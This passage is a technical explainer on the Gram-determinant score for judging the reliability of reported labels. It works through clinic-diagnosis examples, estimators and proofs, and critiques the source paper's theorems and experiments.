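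For a general garbling, let T(k, j) again be the probability of changing reported label j to k. The misreport matrix changes from Q to QTᵀ, so det(Q) is multiplied by det(T). Each column of T is a list of probabilities that sum to one, so its length as a vector is at most one. |det(T)| is the volume of the box whose edges are these columns, and that volume is at most the product of the edge lengths, so |det(T)| is at most one. Kong uses this argument, which rests on Hadamard's inequality, and also shows when |det(T)| equals one. The edges must all have length one, which means that each label goes to a single new label with certainty, and they must be at right angles, which means that no two labels go to the same one. Only a relabelling meets both conditions, so every other garbling of a report with a positive score lowers the score.

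The factor det(T) does not depend on the test, so moving a fifth of the "healthy" reports lowers the score by 36% whether the test is excellent or barely informative.

### The ordering theorem

Chen and colleagues' main theorem states which of the orderings Γ preserves if the scorer knows PQ exactly. It covers every experiment with linearly independent columns.

Γ preserves the exact match ordering against every misreport except a relabelling. This follows from the volume argument, because every false report has the same misreport matrix as some garbling of the truth. The result also requires each label to occur at least once in the true data, a condition that the proof uses but the theorem doesn't state. If a clinic has no sick patients this month, the "sick" row of Q is empty, and every possible report, including the honest one, scores zero.

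Γ also preserves Blackwell dominance when the misreport matrices are invertible and the diagonal entry is strictly the largest in each row, the same two conditions the ordering needs. For the clinic that overdiagnosed its 150 sick patients, det(Q) was initially 0.10 × 0.45 − 0.05 × 0.40 = 0.025. Randomly retracting a fifth of the "sick" diagnoses made more labels correct but lowered det(Q) to 0.020. Γ ranks the first report higher, as Blackwell dominance requires.

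The guarantee for Hamming error and other distances is much weaker. Suppose there are d labels, no true label is more than L times as common as any other, at least half of the records with each true label are correct, and the share of false labels is at most 1/(64L²d²). Then Γ ranks one report above another whenever the first report's total error is less than 1/(4LΔ) times the second's, where Δ is the ratio of the largest possible mistake to the smallest. For Hamming error, Δ is one.

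These limits are strict. With two equally common labels, at most one record in 256 may be wrong, and one report must have less than a quarter as many errors as the other. Among 1,000 patients, that allows three errors, and no two imperfect reports within that limit differ by enough. The theorem then guarantees only that the truth ranks first, which already follows from the exact match result. The smallest error counts for which it can rank two imperfect reports are one and five, which require at least 1,280 records. If 10% of patients are sick, L is nine, and the smallest counts are one and 37, which require at least 767,232 records.

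The limits are so strict because the proof has to work for any number of labels. It approximates det(Q) by the product of its diagonal entries and bounds what this leaves out. With two labels no approximation is needed. Let s be the share of patients who are truly sick, a the share of all records that hide a sick patient, and b the share that add a false case. Multiplying out the determinant gives

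det(Q) = s(1 − s) − (1 − s)a − sb.

When s is one half, this is 0.25 − 0.5(a + b), so only the total number of errors matters. A clinic with 10% false labels scores the same 0.0196 whether it upcodes 100 healthy patients, hides 100 sick ones, or makes 50 mistakes in each direction. Γ then preserves the complete Hamming ordering as long as fewer than half of all labels are wrong. For unequal frequencies, the formula implies that a report with less than 1/L as many errors as another always scores higher, provided at least half of each label is correct. This result is far more useful than the general theorem but applies only to two labels.

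With three labels, Γ can get the Hamming ordering wrong even when the labels are equally common. Γ ranks annotator A from the previous section above annotator B, because det(Q) is proportional to 0.8³ + 0.2³ = 0.52 for A and to 0.7³ + 0.3³ = 0.37 for B. This ranking is correct if the image classifier errs 26% of the time, but wrong if the classifier is perfect.

The paper's appendix also works through a two-label case, but the entries of its Q sum to one half instead of one, so the printed score is a sixteenth of what it should be. With the entries doubled, the score for two equally common labels with a share δ of each misreported is

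Γ = (p₁ − p₂)²(1 − 2δ)²/16,

where p₁ and p₂ are the test's two positive rates. The clinic's rates and a δ of 0.1 give 0.0196 again. The slip doesn't affect any ranking, since it divides every score by the same number.

The formula is symmetric around δ = 0.5, where the score is zero. A report with 90% of its labels wrong therefore scores the same as one with 10% wrong, because it is close to a complete relabelling. Chen and colleagues' drawing of the shrinking volume shows a similar case with three labels and 90% of the records wrong. The source reports most of the first label as the second, most of the second as the third, and most of the third as the first, yet the score is still 23% of the honest one. Random errors would reduce the score to the same level with only about 20% of the labels wrong. Truth still ranks first in both examples, as the exact match result implies, but a high score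 implies few errors only if something rules out near-relabellings.

### Errors on a rare label

If only 100 of a clinic's 1,000 patients are sick, the formula for det(Q) gives a weight of 0.9 to hiding a sick patient and 0.1 to adding a false case. Each hidden case therefore lowers det(Q) nine times as much as each false case.

| Report | det(Q) | Γ |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.090 | 0.0040 |
| 50 healthy patients reported as sick | 0.085 | 0.0035 |
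| 50 sick patients reported as healthy | 0.045 | 0.0010 |

Both false reports have errors in 5% of all records. But hiding 50 cases misreports half of the sick, while padding with 50 cases misreports under 6% of the healthy. Γ depends on these proportions. For two labels, det(Q) divided by its value under honest reporting equals the share of the sick reported correctly plus the share of the healthy reported correctly, minus one. The ratio is 1 + 0.944 − 1 = 0.944 for padding and 0.5 + 1 − 1 = 0.5 for hiding.

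The effect is large enough to reverse a ranking by number of errors. If the clinic hid 40 sick patients, det(Q) would be 0.054. If it reported 300 healthy patients as sick, det(Q) would be 0.060, so the report with 300 errors would rank above the one with 40.

An insurer that pays per diagnosis would find this unattractive. The clinic that adds 50 false cases increases its billing by 50%, from 100 sick patients to 150, but loses only 11% of its score. The rarer the condition, the less Γ penalises upcoding it. The weights are about right for a health agency that worries about concealed infections rather than invented ones.

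### Scores from different sources

On the same blood test, the honest clinic with 100 sick patients scores 0.0040, while the balanced clinic that falsely reported 200 healthy patients as sick scores 0.0110, nearly three times as much. The balanced clinic would have to report 320 false labels for its score to fall as low as the honest clinic's.

This doesn't contradict the theorem, because all of the orderings compare reports on the same true data. For an honest report, Q is a diagonal matrix of the label frequencies, so det(Q) is their product: 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for one clinic and 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 for the other. The product is largest when all labels are equally common. Γ is therefore higher when a source's data are more balanced, and an insurer that ranked clinics by Γ would be ranking them partly by how many of their patients are sick. A clinic's score may also drop when its patients become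 healthier, even if its reporting is as good as ever.

The number of labels matters even more. With ten equally common labels, the product of the frequencies is 10⁻¹⁰, and an honest report scores at most 10⁻²⁰.

Dividing by the product of the true frequencies would solve the problem, but the scorer knows only the reported ones. Whether it can use those instead depends on what other properties the score should have.

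### The same ranking under every experiment

A scorer who could see the true data could use them as the observations. P would then be the identity matrix, and the score would be Γ(Q) = det(Q)². Chen and colleagues call a score experiment-agnostic if it ranks any two reports on the same data the same way under every admissible experiment as it would if the scorer saw the true data. Γ is experiment-agnostic because, by the factorisation, P only multiplies both reports' scores by the same positive number.

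Most measures of dependence lack this property. Suppose the clinic with 100 sick patients has two possible reports, one that adds 50 false cases and one that hides 25 real ones. Mutual information, measured in bits, ranks them differently depending on the test:

| | Perfect test | Positive for 80% of the sick, 10% of the healthy |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual information, 50 cases added | 0.331 | 0.111 |
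| Mutual information, 25 cases hidden | 0.303 | 0.117 |
| Γ, 50 cases added | 0.0072 | 0.0035 |
| Γ, 25 cases hidden | 0.0046 | 0.0022 |

Changing the laboratory's test could thus reverse the mutual information ranking of two unchanged reports. The Γ ranking would stay the same, although here it puts the report with twice as many errors first. An experiment-agnostic score gives a stable ranking, but not necessarily one that suits the user.

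The property was in use before reliability scoring. *L_DMI* (2019) trains classifiers on data with noisy labels by maximising the determinant of the joint table of predictions and labels, because the determinant ranks two classifiers in the same order against the noisy labels as against the correct ones.

Chen and colleagues also prove a uniqueness theorem, and their abstract presents Γ as the only score, up to scaling, with the same ranking under every experiment. The precise statement is about functions S that assign a positive number to each invertible square table and vary continuously. It assumes that multiplying a table by a positive number t multiplies S by some amount that depends only on t. If S(Q) ≥ S(Q′) holds exactly when S(PQ) ≥ S(PQ′) does, for all invertible tables P, Q and Q′, then S is a constant times a power of det(QᵀQ). (A negative power would rank the reports in reverse,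 so the requirement that truth come first is still needed to settle the direction.)

The published proof shows that such a function must turn products of tables into products of numbers, and that only functions of the determinant do so continuously. There is also a more visual argument, similar to the one about cat, dog and fox. Let I be the table that leaves every point of the plane in place, and let R be the table that rotates the plane by 120 degrees. Three such rotations bring every point back to where it started, so R³ = I. Suppose S(R) were higher than S(I). Multiplying both tables by R must preserve the order, so S(R²) would be higher than S(R), and S(R³) higher still. Then S(I) would be higher than itself, which is impossible. For the same reason, S(R) can't be lower than S(I), so the two are equal.

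The same holds for any table that returns to I after finitely many repetitions. Combinations of such tables produce every table whose determinant is 1 or −1, so S must give all of these the same value. Therefore, any two tables whose determinants have the same absolute value must get the same value from S.

However, the rotation has negative entries, which cannot be probabilities. The theorem requires a stable ranking under every invertible P, but each column of a real experiment consists of probabilities that sum to one. Among square tables of this kind, only relabellings return to I when applied repeatedly. For real experiments, the argument therefore shows only that relabelling must not change the score, which leaves room for other scores.

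### Adjusting for the reported frequencies

One of these other scores uses the reported frequencies. Let r(j) be the share of records with reported label j, and divide Γ by the squared product of all the r(j). Dividing each column of Q by its r(j) gives the table Q_{x|x̂}, whose entry (i, j) is the share of reported group j that truly has label i. The determinant shrinks by the same factors, so the adjusted score equals

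det(PᵀP) × det(Q_{x|x̂})².

The adjusted score is detail-free because the scorer can count the reported labels. It is also experiment-agnostic for every genuine experiment with linearly independent columns. The test does not affect how many patients the clinic reports as sick, so changing the test still multiplies every report's score by the same number.

An honest report still ranks first. Each of its reported groups is pure, so det(Q_{x|x̂}) is one. Each column of Q_{x|x̂} is a probability distribution, so if a report uses all the labels but is neither honest nor a relabelling, Hadamard's inequality puts the determinant strictly between −1 and 1. A report that leaves out a label has a Γ of zero, and its adjusted score can be set to zero as well.

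The adjusted score also preserves Blackwell dominance, under the same conditions as Γ. This is less obvious, because garbling could lower the product of the reported frequencies and so raise the score. If a garbling T changes the list of frequencies from r to Tr, it multiplies the square root of the score by |det(T)| × ∏r(j) / ∏(Tr)(j), where ∏ is the product over all labels. Multiplying out ∏(Tr)(j) gives only non-negative terms, some of which add up to ∏r(j) times the permanent of T, which is the determinant with all its minus signs changed to plus. The permanent is at least as large as |det(T)|, so this factor is at most one, and it equals one only when T is a relabelling.

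The two scores nevertheless disagree about the clinic with 100 sick patients. In this table both are shown before squaring and relative to an honest report:

| Report | Γ, before squaring | Adjusted score, before squaring |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 1 | 1 |
| 50 cases added | 0.944 | 0.667 |
| 50 cases hidden | 0.500 | 0.947 |
| 99 cases hidden | 0.010 | 0.901 |

Γ and the adjusted score each rank the truth first, preserve Blackwell dominance and keep the same ranking under every genuine experiment, yet they put the two reports with 50 errors in opposite orders. So the uniqueness theorem is correct for the class of tables it assumes, but Γ is not the only score with a stable ranking under the experiments a scorer could face. The theorem doesn't rule out the adjusted score because that score's ranking can change under tables that are not experiments. If P multiplied the row for the truly sick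 by ten and left the other row alone, the adjusted values of the second and third reports would become 0.952 and 0.643, and their order would flip. No test has such a table, since one of its columns sums to ten instead of one.

Any weighted geometric mean of the two scores also passes the same checks, so there is a continuous range of alternatives between them. Chen and colleagues come close to this point in their conference poster, where the picture that motivates Γ shows the adjusted version, the volume spanned by the columns of PQ_{x|x̂}.

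Work on peer prediction starts from a different requirement and finds a similar freedom. In *Sample Complexity of Peer Prediction*, Aznag, Bowers and colleagues (2026) study measures of dependence between two people's yes-or-no reports that never rise under garbling and can be estimated without bias from a fixed number of tasks. With four or five tasks, the squared determinant is the only such measure, apart from constant multiples. With six, another is the squared determinant times a factor that grows as the label frequencies become more unequal. Kong extends this to any number of labels n, showing that such a measure needs at least 2n tasks and is always the squared determinant times some polynomial. The garbling requirement does not determine which polynomial to use.

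Γ depends on how many of the sick and how many of the healthy the clinic labels correctly, while the adjusted score depends on how far a reader can trust each label. Before squaring, the adjusted score relative to its value under honest reporting is the share of "sick" reports that are true plus the share of "healthy" reports that are true, minus one. Adding 50 false cases makes a third of the "sick" reports false, so the squared adjusted score falls by more than half, while Γ falls by 11%. The adjusted score therefore suits an insurer worried about upcoding.

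The adjusted score also makes sources partly comparable. If the blood test's positive rate among the sick is the same at every clinic, and so is its positive rate among the healthy, then every honest clinic gets det(PᵀP), which is 0.49 here, however many of its patients are sick. Every clinic that misreports gets less, unless it relabels. The heavily padded balanced clinic gets 0.25. The score can't be used to rank dishonest clinics by how often they lie, because the same habit of upcoding makes "sick" reports less trustworthy where few patients are sick.

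In the last row of the table, a clinic reports one sick patient and hides the other 99. It still gets 81% of the honest adjusted score after squaring, because its single "sick" report is true and so are 90% of its "healthy" reports. Γ cuts the clinic's score to a ten-thousandth of the honest value. The adjusted score would be close to useless for a health agency trying to find concealed cases.

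## Estimating the score from a finite dataset

The scores so far used the exact table PQ. A real scorer has only counts, which approximate that table, and Chen and colleagues propose two ways to estimate Γ from them. The plug-in estimator is simple and accurate for large datasets but can score a lie above the truth in small ones. The stratified-matching estimator is noisier, but they designed it to give the truth the highest score on average, even in small datasets.

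### The plug-in estimator

The plug-in estimator treats the observed shares as if they were PQ. The scorer counts the records with each combination of report and observation, divides by N to get a table R, and calculates det(RᵀR). Suppose the padded clinic's 1,000 patients produce these counts:

| | Reported sick | Reported healthy |
|---|---|---|
| Test positive | 402 | 43 |
| Test negative | 198 | 357 |

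The estimated area is 0.402 × 0.357 − 0.043 × 0.198 = 0.135, so the estimated score is 0.0182. The exact value is 0.0196.

Like the exact Gram matrix, RᵀR contains shares of matching pairs of records. But the pairs in RᵀR include each record paired with itself. These pairs always match, so the diagonal entries are slightly too high.

The paper does not work out the effect of these self-matches, but it is easy to do with two labels and two results. The estimated area is correct on average. The average of a square is the square of the average plus the variance, so the expected plug-in score is Γ plus the variance of the estimated area. For the honest clinic with 1,000 patients, the variance is 0.00003, which adds 0.1% to the score.

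In a small dataset with a weak test, the variance can be larger than the score itself. Take a clinic with 100 patients, 10 of them sick, and a test that is positive for 50% of the sick and 40% of the healthy. Compare an honest report with one that lists 40 healthy patients as sick (all figures in millionths):

| Report | Γ | Variance of the area | Expected plug-in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 81.0 | 224.1 | 305.1 |
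| 40 false cases | 25.0 | 602.5 | 627.5 |

The false report's Γ is less than a third of the honest report's, but its expected plug-in score is twice as high. This is because it splits the patients into two groups of 50, and equal groups make the estimated area noisier. The variance is inversely proportional to the number of patients, so if the percentages stay the same, the honest report has the higher expected score from about 680 patients on.

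Chen and colleagues therefore claim only that the plug-in estimator preserves the orderings asymptotically. For any fixed experiment and any two misreport matrices that Γ ranks, the expected plug-in scores have the same order once the dataset is large enough. The required size depends on P and on both misreport matrices, which the scorer doesn't know.

### How many records the plug-in estimator needs

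Chen and colleagues also bound the estimation error. With probability at least 1 − δ, the plug-in score is within a fraction ε of Γ if

N ≥ 100 d² ln(d/δ) / (λ²ε²),

where d is the number of labels and λ is the smallest eigenvalue of the Gram matrix (PQ)ᵀ(PQ). This eigenvalue is close to zero when some reported group's observations are nearly a blend of the other groups'. The bound holds for every ε below a constant that the paper leaves unspecified.

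For the honest clinic, λ is 0.120. An accuracy of 10% with 95% confidence then requires

100 × 4 × ln(40) / (0.120² × 0.1²) ≈ 10 million records.

For the padded report, λ is 0.075 and the requirement rises to 26 million.

These figures are a poor guide to how much data the clinic's insurer needs. For the honest clinic, a direct calculation gives the estimated area a standard deviation of 0.0056 at 1,000 patients, or 3.2% of its value. Squaring the area doubles the relative error to 6.4%. The insurer would reach 10% accuracy with 95% confidence at about 1,600 patients, while the bound requires over 6,000 times as many.

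The bound is loose because it covers every experiment and because its proof first bounds the error of the whole matrix, then assumes that this error affects the determinant as badly as possible. In an extreme case, with ten equally common labels and perfect observations, the bound requires 53 billion records for an honest report, even though perfect observations leave no randomness and the plug-in score is exact for a dataset of any size.

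Ranking two reports on the same patients takes less data than measuring either score, because the two estimates share much of their noise. Suppose an otherwise honest clinic reports some healthy patients as cases. If both estimated areas are positive, multiplying out the two determinants shows that the honest report gets the higher plug-in score exactly when those patients test positive less often than the clinic's patients as a whole. About 45% of the balanced clinic's patients test positive, so with 10 false cases the false report scores higher only if at least five of those 10 patients test positive, which happens about once in 600 times. With a single false case, it scores higher one time in ten.

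No fixed number of records would be enough for every comparison. Chen and colleagues point out that the Gram matrices of two reports can be arbitrarily close, so their error bound does not give a dataset size that guarantees the estimator will order every pair correctly.

### The stratified-matching estimator

The stratified-matching estimator never compares a record with itself. It works as follows:

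1. If any of the d labels appears fewer than twice in the report, return zero.
2. Otherwise, draw two different records at random for each reported label. Put one in a "row" set and the other in a "column" set, so that each set has one record per label.
3. Draw a random permutation σ of the labels, which pairs the row record for each label i with the column record for label σ(i).
4. If any pair has different observations, return zero. If all pairs match, return d! times the product of the squared reported frequencies, with a plus sign if σ consists of an even number of swaps and a minus sign if it consists of an odd number.

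The padded clinic reports 60% of its patients as sick and 40% as healthy, so a full match is worth 2 × 0.6² × 0.4² = 0.1152. Suppose the scorer draws these four patients:

| | Reported sick | Reported healthy |
|---|---|---|
| Row record | positive | negative |
| Column record | positive | negative |

With two labels, σ is equally likely to leave them in place or swap them. If σ leaves them in place, the scorer compares sick with sick and healthy with healthy, both pairs match, and the score is 0.1152. If σ swaps them, the scorer compares the row's sick patient with the column's healthy one and vice versa, neither pair matches, and the score is zero. If all four patients had tested positive, the score would have been 0.1152 or −0.1152 with equal probability.

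This procedure samples one term of the determinant, which is a sum over all permutations, each with a plus or minus sign. Multiplying by d! corrects for sampling only one term, and the frequencies correct for drawing equally from common and rare labels.

A single draw is a very noisy estimate. For the honest balanced clinic, the average score is 0.0306, but a draw returns 0.125 in 28% of cases, −0.125 in 3% and zero in the other 69%. Adding patients does not reduce this noise, because each draw still uses only four of them. But the scorer can repeat the draw many times on the same report and average the results. Averaging leaves the expected score unchanged, so any guarantee about expected scores still holds, and it reduces the noise to about the level of the plug-in estimator.

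Chen and colleagues state that this estimator preserves the exact match ordering at finite size for every experiment with linearly independent columns. They assume that at least half of the records with each true label are correct, that no true label is more than L times as common as another, and that N is at least 2Ld. The last two conditions ensure that every true label occurs at least twice. The minimum is four patients for a balanced clinic and 36 for a clinic where 10% of patients are sick, since L is then nine. The proposition does not cover Blackwell dominance or Hamming error.

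In the example of the 100 patients with the weak test, the plug-in estimator favoured the false report. With stratified matching, the honest report's expected score is more than three times that of the false report.

### Checking the finite-sample proof

The published proof has two errors. The smaller one is that it gives the expected score of an honest report as det(PᵀP), which omits the squared label frequencies used in the last step of the procedure. For the honest balanced clinic, the correct value is 0.49 × 0.5² × 0.5² = 0.0306, not 0.49. Restoring the frequencies does not by itself weaken the argument.

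The other error does leave a gap in the proof. The proof relies on a false report's expected score being at most its Γ, and on the earlier result that Γ is highest for the truth. It justifies the bound by treating the row and column sets as two sets drawn at random from all possible sets, required only to differ. But the procedure imposes the stronger condition that they have no record in common. The bound still holds with two labels but can fail with three, as two examples not in the paper show.

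Suppose a dataset has nine pictures, three each of cats, dogs and foxes. A useless annotator puts one picture of each animal under each label. The three reported groups are identical mixtures, so Γ is zero. For each label, the scorer draws a row picture and a different column picture. Averaged over the permutation and the observations, a draw contributes to the score only if the three row pictures show different animals and the three column pictures do too. Of the 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 equally likely draws, 12 meet this condition. In each of the 12, the column animals are the row animals moved round by one or two places, which takes two swaps, so the sign is positive. The useless report's expected score is therefore 12/216 = 1/18 of the honest report's, instead of zero.

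This example doesn't meet the proposition's conditions because the annotator labels only a third of the pictures correctly. A smaller example, with two pictures of each animal, does meet them. The annotator labels one picture in each pair correctly and mislabels the other, calling a cat a dog, a dog a fox, or a fox a cat. Half of each animal's labels are correct, and N is 6, the minimum. Γ is 1/16 of its honest value, but the expected stratified-matching score is 1/4 of the honest one.

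The truth still ranks first in both examples, and a short argument shows why, at least when the scorer leaves out the frequencies. Each draw then contributes det(PᵀP) times 1, 0 or −1. The factor is 0 if two records in the row set, or two in the column set, have the same true label. Otherwise its sign depends on the order in which the true labels appear under the reported ones in each set. An honest report puts every true label in its own place in both sets, so every draw contributes det(PᵀP), the maximum. A false report can equal this only if every choice of one record per reported label gives d different true labels. Each reported group must then contain a single true label, which makes the report a relabelling.

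This argument needs only a linearly independent experiment and at least two records with each true label. It holds no matter how many labels are wrong or how unequal their frequencies are. Without the frequencies, the procedure estimates the adjusted score from the previous section, not Γ.

With the frequencies, the argument still works when all true labels are equally common, because no lie can then raise the product of the frequencies. When they are unequal, the scorer can make a small change to the weights, replacing the squared count n(j)² with n(j) × (n(j) − 1), where n(j) is the number of records with reported label j. The expected score then becomes a sum over all ways of picking a row set and a column set. Under an honest report, every pair of disjoint sets that each contain one record of every true label contributes 1 to the sum. A false report can only remove some of these pairs,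 by giving two records in a set the same reported label, or make their contribution negative. The honest report therefore scores highest, tied only with relabellings. For large datasets, the score is almost the same as with the squared counts.

Frongillo (2026), in *Joint-task truthfulness of the DMI mechanism*, uses a similar argument about signs for an older estimator, Kong's determinant mutual information scheme. The scheme splits the records into two parts fixed in advance, makes a table of counts for each part, and multiplies the determinants of the two tables. Frongillo proves that truth remains a best report even for someone who sees all their records before planning the whole report. The proof requires each observation to depend only on its own record, as it does when an experiment P produces the observations.

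However, a fixed split lets more false reports tie with truthful ones in expected score. With three labels, a source that knows the split can rotate the label names in one part and report the other part truthfully. Half the records are then wrong, but the expected score does not change because a rotation of three labels has a positive sign. Drawing records at random from the whole dataset prevents this.

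### The minimum number of records

The stratified-matching estimator uses two records per label, and Kong's 2026 paper shows that no estimator of its kind can use fewer. Kong assumes that the pairs of report and observation are independent draws from one joint table, whereas Chen and colleagues treat the true data and the reports as fixed.

The result follows from the algebra of unbiased estimates, which are correct on average for every possible table. The probability of a sequence of k records is a product of k entries of the joint table. The expected value of a score computed from k records is a weighted sum of such products, so it is a polynomial of degree at most k. Conversely, every polynomial of degree k has an unbiased estimate from k records. Mutual information contains logarithms and is not a polynomial, so no fixed number of records gives an unbiased estimate of it.

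Kong then considers polynomials that are zero when reports and observations are independent and never rise when someone garbles the reports. With n labels and at least n possible observations, every such nonzero polynomial has degree at least 2n. The Gram determinant has degree 2n, so it attains the minimum. This corresponds to four records for a clinic with two labels and 20 for ten kinds of image.

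With two labels and two results, a polynomial that is zero for every independent table must contain the determinant as a factor, because a table is independent exactly when its determinant is zero. If the determinant appeared only once, the polynomial would change sign where the determinant does. But garbling a report into pure noise gives a score of zero, so a score that garbling cannot raise is never negative. The determinant must therefore appear at least twice, which takes at least four records.

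This also explains why Aznag and colleagues found no alternative to the squared determinant with four or five records. Four records allow no other factor, and a fifth allows only one that is linear in the table's entries. Aznag and colleagues also require that the score not rise when someone garbles the observations, so swapping the names of the labels or results must not change it. All four entries then need the same coefficient, and since the entries sum to one, the factor is a constant.

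With six records the factor can be quadratic, and they give the example

1 + (difference between the two reported frequencies)² + (difference between the two result frequencies)².

For the clinic with 100 sick patients among 1,000, adding 50 false cases lowers Γ by 11% but lowers this alternative by 17%, because the false cases also bring the reported frequencies closer together. The minimum number of records required therefore narrows the choice to Γ only for a scorer who has almost no data, while an insurer with thousands of records can choose among many scores.

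Aznag and colleagues also give the best unbiased estimate of the squared determinant for two labels and any number of records from four up. Let a and c be the numbers of positive and negative tests among the reported sick, and b and d the same numbers among the reported healthy. The estimate is

[a(a − 1)d(d − 1) + b(b − 1)c(c − 1) − 2abcd] / [N(N − 1)(N − 2)(N − 3)].

No unbiased estimate from the same number of records has a lower variance than this one. Averaging the stratified-matching estimator over all possible draws with the weights n(j) × (n(j) − 1) gives the same estimate, if the scorer divides by N(N − 1)(N − 2)(N − 3) instead of N⁴. The scorer thus gets the finite-size guarantee from a table of four counts, without random draws.

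For the 1,000 patients at the start of this section, the formula and the plug-in estimator both give 0.0182. With only four records, they differ a lot. If two patients are sick and positive and two are healthy and negative (or the other way round), the formula gives 1/6 and the plug-in estimator gives 1/16. If there is one patient of each kind, the formula gives −1/12 and the plug-in estimator gives zero. In every other case, the formula gives zero and the plug-in estimator gives a value from zero to 9/256. Aznag and colleagues also consider letting the number of records vary, which makes it possible to estimate other measures of dependence, including some based on proper scoring rules.

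### Fewer observation values than labels

If a clinic reports three disease stages and the insurer sees a test with two results, Γ is always zero, because three vectors in a plane span no volume. Kong proves that this problem extends beyond the determinant to every score that is zero under independence, cannot rise under garbling, and has an unbiased estimate from a fixed number of records. Any such score is zero for every table when observations have fewer possible values than there are labels.

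The proof begins with a report that leaves one label unused. Suppose the clinic calls patients healthy or early-stage but never late-stage. If it relabels a small random subset of the healthy group as late-stage, the score must stay the same, because merging the two groups restores the original table. If the subset instead has a slightly higher or lower share of positive tests than the healthy group, merging still restores the original table, so the score cannot be lower than before. The score is therefore at a minimum when the subset is random, and small changes to the subset's mix of results have no first-order effect on the score.

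The same is true of a sliver of the early-stage group. Because the score is smooth, letting the slivers shrink to nothing shows that moving patients between the healthy and early-stage groups has no first-order effect either. The clinic could then move the whole early-stage group into the healthy group bit by bit without changing the score. Everyone would end up with the same label, so the reports would be independent of the tests and the score would be zero. Since the moves didn't change the score, it must also have been zero before them.

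With three labels and two results, this is enough to make every table score zero. A report that calls every positive patient late-stage and every negative patient healthy leaves the early-stage label unused, so it scores zero. Randomly changing its labels at suitable rates can produce any table with the same share of positive tests. Such garbling cannot raise the score, so none of those tables can score above zero.

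More patients would not help, because the result holds for every fixed number of records. Mutual information avoids this result because its slope is not continuous where a label's frequency reaches zero, so it can still rank the truth first for a test with two results and three disease stages that have different positive rates. An estimate of mutual information can do the same for any given test if the dataset is large enough, but no fixed size is enough for all tests.

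The scorer could also accept protection against fewer kinds of misreport. Kong describes a measure that sums the squared differences between the joint table and the table that independence would produce. It can be estimated without bias from four records, however many labels there are, and it is positive whenever reports and observations are related. It never rises when someone mixes relabelling with reports that ignore the truth. But merging two labels can raise it, in Kong's example from 1/12 to 1/9, so it is a poor choice for an insurer whose clinics might merge a lower-paid diagnosis into a better-paid one.

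The insurer can fix the problem more directly by getting a richer observation, such as two tests with four combined results, or by asking for only two diagnoses.

### Kernels for continuous observations

Counting matches works only if observations repeat. Two patients almost never have exactly the same blood sugar reading, and two photographs almost never produce the same list of features. Instead of checking for exact matches, Chen and colleagues therefore use a kernel, a function K(y, y′) that measures how similar two observations are. One example is the Gaussian kernel, exp(−‖y − y′‖²/σ²), where ‖y − y′‖ is the distance between the observations. It equals 1 for identical observations and falls towards zero as they move apart, at a rate set by the width σ.

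Both estimators work as before, with K in place of the ones and zeros for matches and mismatches. With unlimited data, the score still factorises as det(G_K) × det(Q)², where the entries of G_K are the average similarities between observations from two true labels. The kernel affects only det(G_K), which does not depend on the report, so any two reports have the same ranking under every suitable kernel.

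A kernel is suitable if det(G_K) is positive for every experiment with linearly independent columns. Chen and colleagues prove this for the Gaussian kernel and for any kernel whose average values distinguish every pair of different distributions of observations. If observations take finitely many values, the scorer can also assign each value a vector and use the inner product as the kernel, as long as the vectors are linearly independent. If each observation is a list of label probabilities from a classifier, the inner product of two lists also works, provided the probabilities are the correct posteriors for the experiment under some prior that gives every label a positive probability. That prior need not match the true label frequencies, but a classifier with distorted probabilities may not meet the condition.

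The plain inner product of continuous measurements has no such guarantee, because it depends only on each group's average. If a disease raises some patients' readings and lowers others' by the same amount, the sick and the healthy can have the same average reading, and the score is then zero for every report. The score is also zero whenever each observation has fewer numbers than there are labels, as in Chen and colleagues' image experiment, which has eight numbers per picture and ten labels. The Gaussian kernel has neither problem.

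However, the estimate depends on the Gaussian kernel's width, σ. If σ is very large, all observations look alike and the score is close to zero. If σ is very small, each observation resembles only itself, so the plug-in estimator counts only self-matches. Its score is then approximately the product of the label counts divided by N to the power 2d. That number depends only on the reported frequencies and is highest for a report that uses all labels equally often, regardless of the truth. The stratified-matching estimator has no self-matches, so its score in this case is near zero rather than misleading.

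A simpler option is to sort the observations into bins and count matches between bins. Binning turns the original experiment into a coarser one with finitely many outcomes, so all the earlier results apply if the coarser experiment still has linearly independent columns. This requires at least as many bins as labels and cut-offs that do not depend on the reports.

In their synthetic tests, Chen and colleagues used as many bins as labels and chose the cut-offs so that each bin held the same number of observations. Their theory does not cover cut-offs calculated from the data in this way, but the binned score generally did at least as well as the Gaussian kernel. Bins are therefore a reasonable first choice for a single blood measurement. Image features have no obvious cut-offs, so a kernel is more useful for them.

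## Testing the score and spotting when it fails

Chen and colleagues tested the Gram determinant score on simulated labels, images and US employment figures. They conclude that it "effectively captures data quality across diverse observation processes". The simulations support this conclusion for random errors in large datasets. But the image result is impossible under the method the paper describes, and unrelated data would often score as high as the employment figures did.

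### Simulated labels

For the main simulation, Chen and colleagues drew 4,000 true labels from five equally likely ones. They filled a five-by-five experiment with random numbers, scaled these into probabilities, and drew one observation per record. Then they corrupted the labels, replacing each with probability p, for values of p from 0 to 0.5. The replacement followed one of six rules:

- a random label out of the five
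- usually the next label up
- one step up or down, with equal probability
- the label with the most similar observations
- label 1 in place of label 2, with no other changes
- a mixture that mostly keeps the true label but favours nearby labels, higher labels and one default label

They ran 100 trials for each rule and each value of p. Under all six rules, the plug-in score fell steadily as p rose, and higher scores went with fewer false labels.

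The replacement depends only on the true label, so every corrupted report is a garbling of the truth. The theory guarantees that such a report scores below the truth if the dataset is large enough. The simulation therefore checks whether the plug-in estimator works with 4,000 records. It doesn't include a source that has seen the observations, which is the case where the theory gives no guarantee.

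Since Γ = det(PᵀP) × det(Q)², the share of the honest score that a report keeps does not depend on the experiment. For random replacement among five labels, it is (1 − p)⁸. Similar calculations, which are not in the paper, work for three of the other rules. With p at 0.5 they give:

| Rule | False labels | Share of the honest score |
|---|---|---|
| Label 1 in place of label 2 | 10% | 25% |
| Random label | 40% | 0.39% |
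| One step up or down | 40% | 0.04% |
| Usually the next label up | 41.5% | 0.29% |

Chen and colleagues report that the score preserves the Hamming ordering across all six rules, but the exact score does not. The report in the last row has slightly more errors than the one above it, yet scores over seven times as high. Both scores are close to zero, so the difference is tiny compared with an honest report's score. The reversal is easier to see between two better reports. Random replacement with 12% false labels keeps 27% of the honest score, while merging two labels with 10% false keeps 25%. These reversals don't contradict the ordering theorem, which for five equally common labels covers only reports with at most one false label in 1,600.

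### Smaller, unbalanced and partly blind datasets

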